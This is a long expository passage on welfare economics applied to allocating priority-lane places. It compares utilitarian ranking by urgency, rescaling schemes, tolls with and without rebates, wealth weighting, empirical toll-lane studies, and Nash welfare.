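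Harsanyi has a better argument against people who think they can judge who is worse off but not who gains more. Suppose they accept cardinal numbers for each person's well-being, agree that a steady user in one situation is exactly as well off as an often-late user in another, and find a second such pair at a higher level. Then moving from the lower level to the higher one is the same gain for both users, so that gain can serve as a common unit. Anyone who uses cardinal numbers and ranks people by how badly off they are has therefore already accepted the comparison that the utilitarian rule needs.

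In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Yew-Kwang Ng proposes a unit that doesn't depend on choices. Ng takes it from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who called the smallest improvement in happiness a person can notice a just perceivable increment. If each increment counts the same for everyone, a driver's urgency is the number of increments between arriving on time and arriving late. This gives the comparison a clear meaning, but it also gives more weight to people who notice smaller changes in their own moods, and a road operator has no practical way to count the increments.

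Harsanyi's own example of the limits of such comparisons is an esoteric form of abstract art. If its admirers report great enjoyment and he feels nothing despite his best efforts, he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or deceive themselves. He thinks this difficulty rarely arises with the "ordinary pleasures and calamities of human life", and being late for work is surely one of those calamities. But the lane example requires us to judge not only that lateness is bad for everyone, but also that one person's bad morning is worse than another's average morning, by enough to justify never serving the second person.

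### When the steady users lose

How often the rule has this effect depends on capacity and on how often people are urgent. Let *c* be capacity, *m* the share of steady users, and *p* the share of days on which the other users are urgent. As before, the other users are above the steady level of 2 on urgent days and below it on easy days. On an average day, urgent users make up a share (1 − *m*)*p* of the population. The controller serves them first, then the steady users, and finally the users having an easy day.

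If *c* is at most (1 − *m*)*p*, the urgent users take every place and the steady users get none. In the running example that limit is ½ × ½ = 0.25, so 20 places are too few. With more capacity, a steady user's chance of a place is

(*c* − (1 − *m*)*p*) ÷ *m*

until it reaches 1. Under the lottery the chance would be *c*. For a steady user to do at least as well as under the lottery, the first expression must be at least *c*. Multiplying by *m* and collecting terms gives (1 − *m*)*c* ≥ (1 − *m*)*p*, and the factor 1 − *m* cancels. The condition is simply that *c* is at least *p*.

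The share of steady users drops out because the average chance of a place is *c* under any rule. As long as some steady users are still waiting, the other users get a place on exactly the days when they are urgent, which are a share *p* of all days. The steady users therefore get more than their fair share of places if *p* is less than *c*, and less if *p* is greater.

| Places per 100 users | Days with a place, steady user | Gain, steady user | Gain, often-late user | Gain of each under the lottery |
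|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 10% | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 70% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Adding places does not help the steady users at first. If the city widens the lane from 20 places to 25, all five new places go to often-late users, while a lottery would raise everyone's gain from 0.4 to 0.5. At 25 places, the steady users are furthest behind what a lottery would give them. The gap then narrows as places are added and closes at 50.

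When more of the users are steady, they are no longer completely excluded, but they are still at a disadvantage. If 80 of the 100 users are steady, only ten others are urgent on an average morning, which leaves ten places for the steady users. Each steady user then gets in on 12.5 per cent of days, still below the fair share of 20 per cent, because *p* is still one half.

Rare urgency has the opposite effect. If the other 50 users have urgency 9 on one day in eight and urgency 1 on the rest, their average is still 2. An average of 6.25 of them are urgent each morning, which leaves 13.75 of the 20 places for the steady users. The steady users get in on 27.5 per cent of days and gain 0.55 a day, more than the lottery's 0.4. The other users get in on only one day in eight, but they gain 1.125 a day because their urgency is 9 whenever they get a place. Both groups therefore gain more than they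 would under the lottery, and neither has reason to prefer it.

Often-late users, whose urgency varies, can also lose under the utilitarian rule if the lane has room for nearly everyone. With 80 steady users, 20 often-late users and 85 places, the ten urgent users and 75 of the steady users fill the lane. A steady user gains 1.875 a day. An often-late user gains only 1.5, all from urgent mornings, compared with 1.7 under the lottery. So the utilitarian rule favours people who are often in a hurry only when places are scarce.

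If everyone has the same urgency process, nobody loses in the long run. Suppose all hundred users are often-late. About 50 are urgent each morning, and each user gets a place on 40 per cent of their urgent mornings, so everyone gains ½ × 3 × 0.4 = 0.6 a day instead of 0.4. People who step aside today go first another day, so everyone gains whether or not a 3 in one life really equals a 3 in another.

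A utilitarian can try to extend this case to people with different processes by pointing to the rest of their lives. If the roles were reversed at a second resource of the same size, so that this lane's steady users were often urgent there, everyone would gain 1.2 a day across the two resources, compared with 0.8 from two lotteries. Whether roles reverse is an empirical question, since a clerk with flexible hours may have time to spare everywhere and a single parent may be in a rush everywhere.

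### A rush hour with 9,000 commuters

The 2025 simulation by Elokda and colleagues adds a choice of departure time to the choice of lane. The simulated motorway carries 60 cars a minute, so 9,000 commuters need 150 minutes to get through. The priority lanes carry 12 of those 60 cars, or 20 per cent. This gives 180 priority places in each of ten 15-minute intervals, or 1,800 in total.

Every commuter would like to leave in the ninth interval. In the priority lanes, leaving early adds 1 unit of discomfort per interval and leaving late adds 4. The ordinary lanes cause 8 units of discomfort at any time, including the queue. A priority place in the ninth interval therefore saves a commuter 8 units, while one in the first interval saves none. Each saving is multiplied by the commuter's urgency that day.

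The four groups of commuters were the same size, and each had average urgency 2. The steady group, which the utilitarian rule never admitted, had urgency 2 every day. Another group had urgency 9 on one day in eight and averaged 1 on the other days. Most of the drivers who displaced the steady group came from the two groups in between, since the group with urgency 9 had only about 280 urgent drivers a day for 1,800 places.

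Elokda and colleagues write that the rule "punished" the steady group, but they do not mean that it left these commuters worse off than before. Without control, the road costs every commuter 8 units, the same as the ordinary lanes do once there are priority lanes. Setting aside a fifth of the road for priority does not slow the ordinary lanes, because a fifth of the cars move to the priority lanes. A steady commuter's average discomfort is 8 × 2 = 16 a day with or without the rule.

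The loss exists only in comparison with some other way of sharing the benefit. Under an equal lottery, each commuter would have a 2 per cent chance of a place in each interval. The savings over the ten intervals add up to 40 units, so the lottery would save a steady commuter 0.02 × 40 × 2 = 1.6 units a day, a tenth of the total. Whether missing that tenth is a punishment depends on whether the commuters had a claim to a share of the new lanes. They plausibly did, as taxpayers and daily users of the road.

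The complete exclusion is also partly due to the numbers chosen. In the earlier CARMA study, Elokda and colleagues used the same road with four slightly different groups of 2,250 drivers. One group had urgency 11 on a tenth of days, one had 6 on a fifth, and one had 3 on half, and all three had urgency 1 otherwise. The fourth had a constant urgency of 2. A toll allocated the places in that study, and it also excluded the fourth group completely. On an average day the other three groups have 225, 450 and 1,125 urgent drivers. These add up to 1,800, exactly the number of places, so the group that is urgent half the time gets five-eighths of them.

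If capacity were slightly higher, say 22 per cent, ranking by urgency would let each steady commuter in on 8 per cent of days. The steady group would still do worse than under a lottery until capacity reached about 26.7 per cent, which is the average frequency of urgent days in the other three groups. The condition for two groups therefore also holds for four.

### Putting everyone on one scale

To correct for some people's numbers running higher than others', a controller could rescale everyone's numbers before adding them. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens axiomatised one version, which they called *relative utilitarianism*. It sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. A driver who reports 30 and 10 where others report 3 and 1 would then gain no advantage, and neither would Robbins's Brahmin.

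The steady users would gain nothing from the rescaling either. The outcomes are long-run plans for the lane, and for both groups the worst plan is never to get a place and the best is to get one every day. The best plan is worth 2 to a steady user and ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 to an often-late user. Both groups have the same range, so the rescaling divides everyone's numbers by 2 and the often-late users still take all 20 places.

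Rescaling works only over a period long enough to include both good and bad days. If each day is rescaled separately, the only outcomes are getting a place or not getting one, so everyone's urgency becomes 1 and the controller can do no better than choose at random.

The range also depends on which plans the controller considers. Suppose the city forbids anyone to use the lane on more than half of all days. No proposed plan breaks this limit, since even under the utilitarian rule the often-late users get in on only 40 per cent of days. But the best plan for a steady user is now worth 2 × ½ = 1, and the best for an often-late user is worth 3 × ½ = 1.5. Dividing the steady user's 2 by 1 gives 2, and so does dividing the often-late user's 3 by 1.5. A plan that gave every place to steady users would therefore score as well as one that gave every place to urgent often-late users. The limit removed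 only irrelevant plans, yet it turned a clear preference into a tie. Hall and colleagues found the same violation of independence in their example of a third plan that nobody intends to carry out.

A range depends only on the best and worst outcomes, so one extreme possibility can shrink a person's say in everything else. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who wanted to compare moral theories as well as people, proposed using the variance instead. The variance is the average squared distance of a person's numbers from their mean, over all the options. Giving everyone the same variance is meant to give everyone an equal say.

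There are four options for each user of the lane: no place ever, a place only on the half of days that are urgent for the often-late user, a place only on the half that are easy for that user, and a place every day. These are worth 0, 1.5, 0.5 and 2 to the often-late user, and 0, 1, 1 and 2 to a steady user, whose days are all alike. The variances are 0.625 for the often-late user and 0.5 for the steady user. Dividing each user's urgency by the square root of their variance turns the steady user's 2 into about 2.8 and the often-late user's 3 on urgent days into about 3.8. The often-late user's lead shrinks from 50 per cent to 34 per cent, but that user is still served first.

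No choice of numbers for the two groups would reverse this result. With options of this kind, the divisor is proportional to the square root of a person's average squared urgency. A steady user's urgency equals that square root, while anyone whose urgency varies has a highest urgency above it. After the division, a steady user is at 1 every day and an urgent user is above 1.

But the size of the lead depends on how the controller lists the options. If all chances of a place between 0 and 1 count equally, with one chance for the steady user and a separate chance for each of the often-late user's two kinds of day, the lead grows to 90 per cent. Normalising by variance therefore has the same weakness as normalising by range. Neither repair addresses the steady users' complaint, which is about how often other people are urgent, not how large their numbers are.

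### How wrong the scale can be

Both repairs assume that the two groups' numbers should be equal by some statistical standard, but that may be wrong. Suppose the often-late users all overstate their urgency by the same factor, so that their true urgency is *k* times what they report. An urgent morning that they report as 3 is really worth 3*k*. If *k* is below 2/3, meaning the reports are too high by more than half, 3*k* is less than 2 and the controller serves the wrong group.

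The loss grows quickly as overstatement increases. At *k* = ½, the 20 places yield 20 × 1.5 = 30 units a day under the rule, whereas serving only steady users would have yielded 40. A lottery would also have yielded 30, with 20 from the steady users and 10 from the others. If the overstatement is larger, the utilitarian rule does worse than drawing lots by its own measure, the sum of gains. Users who know how the controller chooses have a reason to overstate.

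Honest errors matter less when they vary from person to person. If half of the often-late users overstate their urgency by a factor of two and the other half understate it, so that *k* is ½ for some and 1.5 for others, the average place still yields 3. The controller gives some places to the wrong individuals but still favours the right group. The utilitarian's best practical answer to Robbins is that the controller only has to know the ratio between two group averages to within a third, not read each driver's mind.

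The rule can tolerate more error in reported urgency when urgent days are rarer. If easy days count as 1 and the average is 2, the urgency on an urgent day must be 1 + 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of days that are urgent. A user who is urgent one day in eight has urgency 9 on that day, and should still go ahead of a steady user, whose urgency is always 2, even if the reports are four times too high. A user who is urgent half the time has urgency 3 on urgent days, and reports that are 51 per cent too high are enough to reverse the order. With 20 places, steady users do worse than under a lottery only when *p* exceeds 0.2, which is when the other users' urgent days count for less than 6. So the rule disadvantages steady users only when the two groups' urgencies are closest, which is also when the controller has to compare strangers' urgency most precisely.

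## Money as the common measure of urgency

A controller who cannot tell which strangers are in the greatest hurry can charge for the lane and see who pays. If an often-late user will pay $3 for a place on a bad morning and a steady user will pay only $2, the often-late user has backed the claim to greater urgency with money. Many economists use these amounts, each person's willingness to pay, as the common scale that the utilitarian rule requires. The controller doesn't have to judge anyone's expression or excuses, and people who exaggerate their urgency have to pay for it.

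Measuring urgency in dollars requires two assumptions about money. Let *u* be a person's urgency today and *m* the gain that a dollar is worth to that person. Someone who gets a place and pays *p* dollars gains *u* − *m* × *p*, so the most they would pay is *u* ÷ *m*. This formula assumes *quasi-linearity*, meaning that losing a dollar lowers the person's gain by *m* whether or not they get a place, and however much they have already paid. That is a fair approximation for a $3 toll and a poor one for a month's rent, because a large payment makes each remaining dollar worth more to the person. Comparing people also requires *m* to be the same for everyone. We can then set *m* to 1, so that willingness to pay equals urgency, but if *m* differs between people, willingness to pay mixes urgency with wealth.

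### How a payment makes honesty worthwhile

If a controller asks people how urgent they are, everyone has a reason to report the highest urgency allowed. Elokda and colleagues cite a 1980 theorem by Aanund Hylland about rules under which nobody ever gains from a false report, and which never pick an outcome when another would help someone and hurt nobody. If there are three or more possible outcomes, any such rule must be a *random dictatorship*, which draws a user at random, carries out that user's favourite outcome, and lets another random user break any tie. For the priority lane, this amounts to a lottery.

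Payments can solve the problem if money meets both conditions above. The standard scheme is the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism*, which the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. Each user states how much money a place is worth to them, and the controller gives the places to the highest bidders. Each winner then pays for the loss they cause everyone else.

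Suppose for now that a dollar is worth 1 unit to every user in the lane example. On an average morning 25 users bid $3, 50 bid $2 and 25 bid $1, and 20 of the 25 highest bidders get places. Each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the other users' total gain. With one winner present, the other 19 winners gain 19 × 3 = 57 units. If that winner had stayed at home, one of the five urgent users who missed out would have had the place, and the others would have gained 60 units. Each of the 20 winners therefore pays $3.

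A user's bid decides whether they win, but not what they pay. A steady user who bids $4 to get in pays $3 for a place worth $2, losing $1. An urgent user who bids too low to win saves $3 but loses a place worth $3. With 30 places, five steady users also get in. Each winner now keeps out a steady user who values a place at $2, so every winner pays $2. An urgent user then gains $1, and lowering their bid from $3 to $2.50 would not reduce the price.

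A toll can reach the same price without bids. With 20 places and a toll of $2.50, all 25 urgent drivers want to enter, so the lane starts to fill and the operator raises the toll until it reaches $3. On the Los Angeles express lanes, as Bento and colleagues describe, a formula does this every five minutes. It changes the toll on each of five stretches of road in proportion to the change in cars per mile, and it reacts more strongly as the lane fills up. The toll on Interstate 405 near Seattle also changes every five minutes, but according to Cook and Li (2024), in *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, it could not exceed $10 in 2019. On most mornings that year, the toll for the full southbound trip had reached $10 by 8 o'clock, so it no longer separated drivers who would pay $11 from those who would pay $30.

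The number of places need not be fixed. In the earlier example with 80 drivers and two roads, each car on the fast road slows every other car there by a quarter of a minute. With 40 cars on it, one more causes 10 minutes of delay in all. Economists since Arthur Pigou in 1920 have proposed charging each driver for the delay they cause to others. A toll worth 10 minutes of a driver's time makes the 10-minute trip on the fast road equivalent to the 20-minute trip on the slow road, so drivers split evenly. Each driver is then no better off than before there was any control, when every trip took 20 minutes. The toll saves 400 minutes a day in total, and whoever collects it receives that entire gain as money.

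### Who keeps the toll

The same thing happens in the lane example. With 20 places at $3, an urgent user pays $3 for a place worth $3, and steady users stay out. The places go to the same people the urgent-first rule would choose, but if the operator keeps the $60 a day in tolls, every user's long-run gain is 0. An equal lottery would give each of them 0.4.

If the operator shares the $60 equally, every user ends the day 0.6 units ahead. Steady users, who never enter the lane, receive 60 cents a day for waiting, paid by the people who go ahead of them. The total gain is 60 units, as under the urgent-first rule, but that rule gives 1.2 units to each often-late user and nothing to the steady users.

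Equal sharing also protects users whose circumstances are different. If *c* is capacity as a share of users and *p* is the price, the revenue per user is *p* × *c* a day, which is just enough to buy a place on a random share *c* of days. Each user can therefore recreate the lottery with the rebate alone, and a user who spends the money differently must prefer the result. So nobody does worse than under the lottery by their own standards, however often they are urgent and whatever a dollar is worth to them. This guarantee does not require comparing people, unlike the claim that the toll serves the most urgent. Some users may do no better than under the lottery, however. From 25 to 74 places, the price is $2 and a steady user gains exactly what the lottery would have given.

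An operator would have to decide who counts as a user. If only people who drive that day receive the rebate, it encourages driving. If anyone can register, people who never used the road will sign up and shrink everybody's share. In a small group, users who expect to lose could bid up the price to enlarge the rebate, but this incentive becomes negligible among thousands of users.

### When a dollar is worth less to some people

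Now suppose the often-late users are richer, so that a dollar is worth only a third as much to them as to the steady users. They bid $9 on urgent mornings and $3 on easy ones, while steady users still bid $2. With 20 places, the same users get in, because the urgent users were already first. With 30 places, the 25 urgent users still go first, but the last five places go to often-late users having an easy day, who outbid the steady users even though their urgency is 1 and the steady users' is 2. The lane produces 25 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 80 units of gain instead of a possible 85.

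A price ranks people by *u* ÷ *m*. It puts two people in the wrong order when the more urgent one values a dollar more, and the ratio between their values of a dollar is larger than the ratio between their urgencies. Here the steady user is twice as urgent as the calm rich user but values a dollar three times as much. The error would be much larger if the often-late users were the poor ones and a dollar were worth three times as much to them. They would bid only $1 on their worst mornings, and the steady users, bidding $2, would take all 30 places.

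How the revenue is used still matters more than the five misplaced drivers. When the often-late users are rich, the price for 30 places is $3 and the revenue is $90. If the operator keeps the revenue, a steady user gains nothing, compared with 0.6 under the lottery. If the operator shares it, a steady user receives 90 cents and is better off than under the lottery. An often-late user gains 1 a day from the lane after paying, and the rebate adds 0.3.

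These figures assume that a dollar is worth three times as much to one person as to another. Willingness to pay was supposed to make such comparisons between people unnecessary, but it replaces the question of whose urgency counts for more with the question of whose dollar counts for more. Assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone is also an answer to that question.

### What drivers on express lanes reveal

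Whether wealth distorts real tolls as much as in the example depends on how much rich and poor drivers differ in what they pay. Bento and his co-authors estimated what Los Angeles drivers were paying for by comparing trips of different lengths at different times. They ran a separate regression for each of 9,054 accounts with at least five trips, relating the toll to the minutes saved, the gain in reliability, and a constant. The constant, which is the value of urgency described earlier, averaged $3.24 a trip, or 87 per cent of the average toll. Drivers valued the time saved at only $8.19 an hour.

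They also tested whether something other than urgency could explain the constant. If drivers were paying for a smoother or safer road, they would pay for it at weekends too, but comparing weekday mornings with weekends still left at least $2.41 of urgency. If drivers overestimated the time they saved, accurate information should have reduced the constant, but it rose to $3.62 when the operator put up signs showing the expected saving.

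The estimated value of urgency varies across people with a standard deviation of $0.99 a trip, but by only $0.16 across hours and days of the week. The second figure reflects only what drivers have in common at a given time, such as Tuesday at 8 o'clock. It does not measure how one driver's urgency differs between a good Tuesday and a bad one, which is the difference that matters for a user who is often late. The two figures therefore don't show that urgency depends more on the person than on the occasion.

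Bento, Roth and Waxman had no data on drivers' incomes, so in *Online Appendix for The Value of Urgency* they used the list prices of users' cars, adjusted for age, as a rough sign of wealth. For each extra $10,000 in car value, the value of urgency was about 6 cents higher per trip, and car prices explained only 0.2 per cent of the differences in urgency between users. Users who saved the least time and users who saved the most came from neighbourhoods with nearly the same average wage, between $19 and $20 an hour. This suggests that wealth hardly affects what people in the toll lane pay to avoid being late. But the data leave out late drivers who could not afford the toll.

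Cook and Li's study of Interstate 405 also covers people who stayed out of the toll lanes. They obtained records of all 9.6 million paid trips in the lanes in 2019 and linked many of them to the typical income of the driver's neighbourhood and the price of the car. They used mobile phone locations to estimate who else might have taken the road. People in the toll lanes had similar incomes to potential drivers in general. In their model of the morning commute, the average driver would pay $20.40 to avoid an hour of travel, and nine drivers in ten would pay between $17.16 and $22.59. The top of that range is only about a third above the bottom, a much smaller gap than the threefold one in the example.

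Payments measure only *u* ÷ *m*, how much the time matters to a person divided by how much a dollar does. If a poor driver and a rich driver would both pay $20 to save an hour, and a dollar matters three times as much to the poor driver, then so does the hour. We would expect similar payments if everyone had the same stake and the same need for money, but also if poorer people had more at stake and less to spend. Payment records cannot distinguish these cases, so a defender of pricing cannot settle the matter by pointing out that tolls seem to favour the rich only slightly.

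### Winners and losers on Interstate 405

Cook and Li also compared the tolls with having the same number of lanes, all free. They estimated the effect on southbound mornings in dollars a day for each income group as a whole. As in the lane example, they found that every group loses if the toll revenue disappears and gains if everyone gets an equal share of it.

| Income of home neighbourhood | Change before sharing the revenue | Change after sharing it equally |
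|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −$4,000 | +$5,000 |
| Second quarter | −$7,400 | +$1,900 |
| Third quarter | −$8,800 | +$600 |
| Highest quarter | −$8,900 | +$1,000 |

The calculation assumes an equal share, which drivers in Washington do not receive. Adding up dollars across drivers also treats *m* as equal for everyone. If a dollar is worth more to poorer drivers, the dollar figures understate both their gain in the last column and their loss in the column before it.

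The lowest quarter does best mainly because of where its members live. The toll rises more slowly with distance than the time saved does. At the height of the morning peak, the median price of a saved minute was $14.65 on one of the shortest routes and 48 cents on the longest. Sixty-one per cent of drivers from neighbourhoods with below-median incomes travelled one of the five longest routes, compared with 36 per cent of other drivers. The same toll formula would favour richer people on a road where they lived farther out.

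Even drivers who seldom pay can benefit. Cook and Li attribute $6,900 of the total daily gain of $8,500 to drivers being able to decide whether to pay after seeing the traffic. Someone who knows that a fast lane will be available in an emergency can leave home later on ordinary days. Paying has this advantage over fixed rotas because only the driver knows which mornings are urgent.

Hall (2015), in *Pareto Improvements from Lexus Lanes*, asks when a toll can help every driver even if nobody gets the revenue back. His answer depends on the drop in flow when a queue forms at a bottleneck, which the lane example leaves out. Cars force their way across lanes and leave gaps, so fewer get through per minute. The median estimate of the drop is 10 per cent. In Hall's illustration, 48 cars a minute set out towards a bottleneck that can pass 40, the queue cuts its flow to 32, and the rush hour lasts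 from 7:00 to 9:20. A toll that varies with the time of day spreads out the departures, keeps the flow at 40, and shortens the rush hour by 28 minutes.

Tolls on every lane would still hurt drivers who would rather lose time than money. If only some lanes have tolls, those lanes flow freely and carry more than their share of the traffic, which leaves less for the free lanes and speeds them up. Drivers in the free lanes gain, and those who pay must gain too, because they could have stayed in the free lanes. Hall shows that everyone gains as long as some of the richest drivers already travel at the peak of the rush hour.

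His estimates for California's State Route 91 show why it matters to keep some lanes free. According to a Cato Institute research brief based on his 2019 paper, tolls on all lanes would raise total welfare by $2,400 per user per year, but some users would lose $2,390. Tolls on half the lanes would raise total welfare by $1,740 per user and leave nobody worse off.

In Cook and Li's study, by contrast, drivers lose before the toll revenue is returned. Hall models the best possible toll, while the toll on Interstate 405 is meant to keep the toll lanes moving at 45 miles an hour. The roads also differ. Drivers on the shortest routes on Interstate 405 cannot use the toll lanes, but they are still worse off when other drivers move into the free lanes. In Los Angeles, Bento and his co-authors found no measurable change in the speed of the free lanes when the toll lanes opened. Hall has shown that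 a toll without rebates can help everyone, but not that existing tolls do.

### New York's charge

New York charges drivers to enter a whole district instead of to use a few lanes. Vickrey first worked out congestion pricing for the city's subway in 1952, according to Elokda and colleagues. The Manhattan charge began in January 2025 at $9 in peak hours, though the authorities had planned $15. Drivers with low household incomes can apply to pay half price after their first ten trips in a month. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme, reported that about 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11 per cent, and that the charge raised more than $500 million. An early study by Cody Cook and colleagues compared the city's traffic with that of other American cities and found that speeds inside the zone had risen by more than a tenth.

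These results show that a charge reduces traffic, but not that the drivers who stayed away had the least urgent trips. The revenue goes to public transport, so a commuter who switched from driving to the subway gets some of it back in kind, while one who gave up the trip altogether may get nothing.

### Correcting for wealth

An operator who knows what a dollar is worth to each user can undo the distortion by weighting the bids. In the example with 30 places, the operator counts each dollar from a rich user as a third of a dollar. The urgent rich users' $9 bids then count as 3, the calm rich users' $3 bids as 1, and the steady users' $2 bids as 2, so the last five places go to steady users. This is equivalent to charging rich users $6 and steady users $2.

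The *Green Book*, the British Treasury's manual for judging public projects, suggests how large such weights might be. It assumes that the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income raised to the power 1.3, so a pound counts about 2.5 times as much to a household on half the median income as to one on the median. On this formula, a threefold gap in weight corresponds to a 2.3-fold gap in income, which is common enough among people on one motorway. Planners who judge road projects often make a cruder correction. According to Cook and Li, the US transport department values an hour of everyday personal travel at half the median wage. Using a single value for everyone gives poor travellers' time more weight than what they would pay for it, and rich travellers' time less.

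Discounts for poorer drivers can leave them worse off when the operator lets the toll lanes slow down. Cook and Li simulated a 50 per cent discount for the lowest income quarter on Interstate 405. Drivers with the discount used the toll lanes more and paid less, but each delayed everyone else as much as any other driver would. Total welfare fell by about $10,000 a day, and the lowest quarter lost about $1,100 because there was less toll revenue to share. A flat $2 discount reduced total welfare by about $6,400. Cook and Li write that it also left the lowest quarter worse off, but their table shows that group gaining about $400.

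The economist Martin Weitzman asked in 1977 when a price gets a scarce good to those who need it most, and when an equal ration does better. A simple version of his argument uses a good that people can buy in any amount, such as fuel. Suppose a person buys *A* + *e* − *B* × *m* × *p*, where *e* is how far that person's need exceeds the average, *m* is the value of a dollar to that person, *p* is the price, and *A* and *B* are the same for everyone. Take as ideal what each person would buy if a dollar had the average value for all. A price then misses the ideal by *B* × *p* times the difference between the person's *m* and the average. An equal ration misses it by *e*. If we judge each method by its average squared error, the price wins when

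variance of *e* > (*B* × *p*)² × variance of *m*.

By Weitzman's test, prices work better than rations when needs vary widely and incomes do not, and rations work better in the reverse case. A priority lane seems to suit a price, since urgency can triple from one day to the next. Drinking water in a drought seems to suit a ration, because everybody needs much the same amount. But the test leaves out what happens to the money, and the lane example shows that this can matter more than who gets the good.

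In *Redistribution through Markets* (2021), Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour study a planner who cannot see who is rich, but can combine prices, lotteries and cash payments in any way, as long as people choose freely among the options. The planner can learn only *u* ÷ *m* from their choices. But a low willingness to pay can be a sign of poverty. If the sign is strong enough, a single price that clears the market is no longer the best scheme. The best scheme may offer buyers a choice between a guaranteed place at a high price and a chance of a place at a low price.

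For example, suppose the operator sells 25 of the 30 places at $8.40 each and gives away the other five by a free draw among everyone who does not buy. An urgent rich user who joined the draw would have a 1 in 15 chance of a place worth $9, or 60 cents on average, the same as the gain from buying at $8.40. Calm and steady users choose the draw. The operator collects $210 and shares it equally. The table compares the schemes, with gains in units of urgency.

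| Scheme for 30 places | Gain, steady user | Gain, often-late user | Total gain from the places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Most urgent first, no payments | 0.2 | 1.5 | 85 |
| One price of $3, operator keeps revenue | 0 | 1.0 | 80 |
| One price of $3, equal rebate | 0.9 | 1.3 | 80 |
| $6 for rich users and $2 for others, equal rebate | 1.6 | 1.03 | 85 |
| $8.40 for a sure place or a free draw, equal rebate | 2.23 | 0.83 | 83.3 |

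The $8.40 scheme makes better use of the places than a single price, without anyone checking incomes, and both groups do better than under the lottery. But steady users benefit mostly from the $2.10 rebate rather than the lane, which in effect taxes rich people when they are in a hurry. Many economists would say that an income tax is a better way to redistribute, and that road operators should charge the price that fills the lane and leave redistribution to the government. Dworczak and his co-authors have in mind planners who cannot rely on the government to do so. The scheme also works only because the urgent users in this example are rich, since a poor nurse on call would face the same $8.40.

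All these corrections still measure urgency in dollars and try to adjust for a dollar being worth more to some people than to others. Bidding with tokens that nobody can buy would remove the effect of wealth on bids, but tokens cannot pay rent, so the steady users would have to be compensated in another way.

### Whether people accept a price

People who answer surveys tend to dislike prices as a way of sharing out scarce things. In 1986, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people to choose the fairest way for a football team to share out too few tickets for a popular match. A queue was chosen by 68 per cent, a lottery by 28 per cent and an auction by 4 per cent. Bruno Frey and Werner Pommerehne asked people in Zurich and Berlin a similar question about hikers who want to buy water on a hot day. In their results, published in 1993, about three quarters accepted first come,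 first served, about a quarter accepted a higher price and about one in seven accepted a lottery. The preference for queues therefore looks consistent, but whether people prefer a price or a lottery seems to depend on the case.

The preference for queues is hard to defend by its results. If drivers could get one of the 20 places by arriving early, and waiting cost everyone the same, they would arrive earlier and earlier until the wait cost 3 units, as much as the place was worth. Everyone's net gain would be 0, just as when the operator keeps the toll, except that nobody would collect anything. A queue also suits people with time to spare, who are unlikely to be running late. Queues may appeal to people because everyone has the same 24 hours in a day, while incomes differ.

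Part of the objection to prices seems to be about who profits. Kahneman and his co-authors described a shop that finds one last popular doll a week before Christmas and auctions it. About three quarters of respondents called this unfair, but about four fifths found it acceptable if the proceeds went to UNICEF. That fits the lane example, where the same $3 toll leaves steady users with nothing or with more than the lottery would, depending on where the money goes. Experience can also change minds. In Stockholm, support for the congestion charge rose from about a third of residents before a trial in 2006 to more than two thirds five years later.

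Elokda and colleagues give political resistance to pricing as a reason to avoid money. Their examples include New York's long debate and the American campaign for net neutrality, which opposed letting internet providers charge for priority. They note that express lanes have met less resistance than city-wide charges because drivers can always use the free lanes. But people may oppose a toll because they think money is a poor measure of need or simply because they would have to pay it, so their resistance is weak evidence about urgency.

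In a field experiment published in 2006, the economist Felix Oberholzer-Gee had assistants approach about 500 people in queues and offer up to $10 to go ahead of them. The more they offered, the more often people let them in, as you would expect in a market for places. But most of those who agreed refused the money. Oberholzer-Gee concluded that people took a large offer as a sign that the stranger really was in a hurry, and thought it wrong to profit from that. However, people can easily exaggerate an offer they don't expect to pay, so a controller who declined the money every morning would soon face the same inflated claims as one who charged nothing.

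## The view that urgency cannot be compared: Nash welfare

Adding up urgency numbers favours people with high numbers, and a toll favours people who can spare the money. Someone who distrusts both measures can compare only how urgent different days are for the same person. *Nash welfare*, the product of people's gains over a benchmark, requires only these comparisons. Elokda and colleagues argue for it in their 2025 article on karma.

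### The case for ignoring scale

Elokda and colleagues begin with users who have equal rights to a resource. They argue that if there is no reason to give one driver lasting priority over another, a driver whose urgency numbers are ten times as large should not get more places. The numbers are needed only to identify which days matter most to that driver.

They also argue that a rule must ignore scale if people are to answer truthfully, because any rule that rewards larger numbers encourages people to inflate them. Nash welfare ignores scale, and *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) contains a short proof that this still holds when the benchmark is an equal lottery over the available options. The paper also gives a two-person case in which someone exploits a mechanism that uses the size of reports without adjustment. Ignoring scale removes only the incentive to inflate numbers, and people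 can still exaggerate how often their needs are urgent.

### Multiplying long-run gains

Person *i*'s net gain, *Gᵢ*, is their long-run average gain minus what they would have under the benchmark, which for the lane is no service. *Long-run Nash welfare* is the product of all the *Gᵢ*, each raised to the power *wᵢ*, and the rule is to choose the plan that maximizes it. The exponent *wᵢ* is a priority weight, equal to 1 for everyone unless some people have special rights. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of *wᵢ* × log *Gᵢ*, which is easier to compute.

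Gains have to be averaged over many days before they are multiplied, because on a single day urgency does not affect which allocation gives the largest product. If a user with urgency *u* has a chance *q* of a place today, the expected gain is *u* × *q*. Multiplying across users gives the product of all the urgencies times the product of all the chances. The controller cannot change the urgencies, so the total is largest when the chances are equal. With 20 places, everyone gets a 20 per cent chance, as in the lottery. Elokda and colleagues suspect that this single-day result is partly why engineers have given Nash welfare so little attention.

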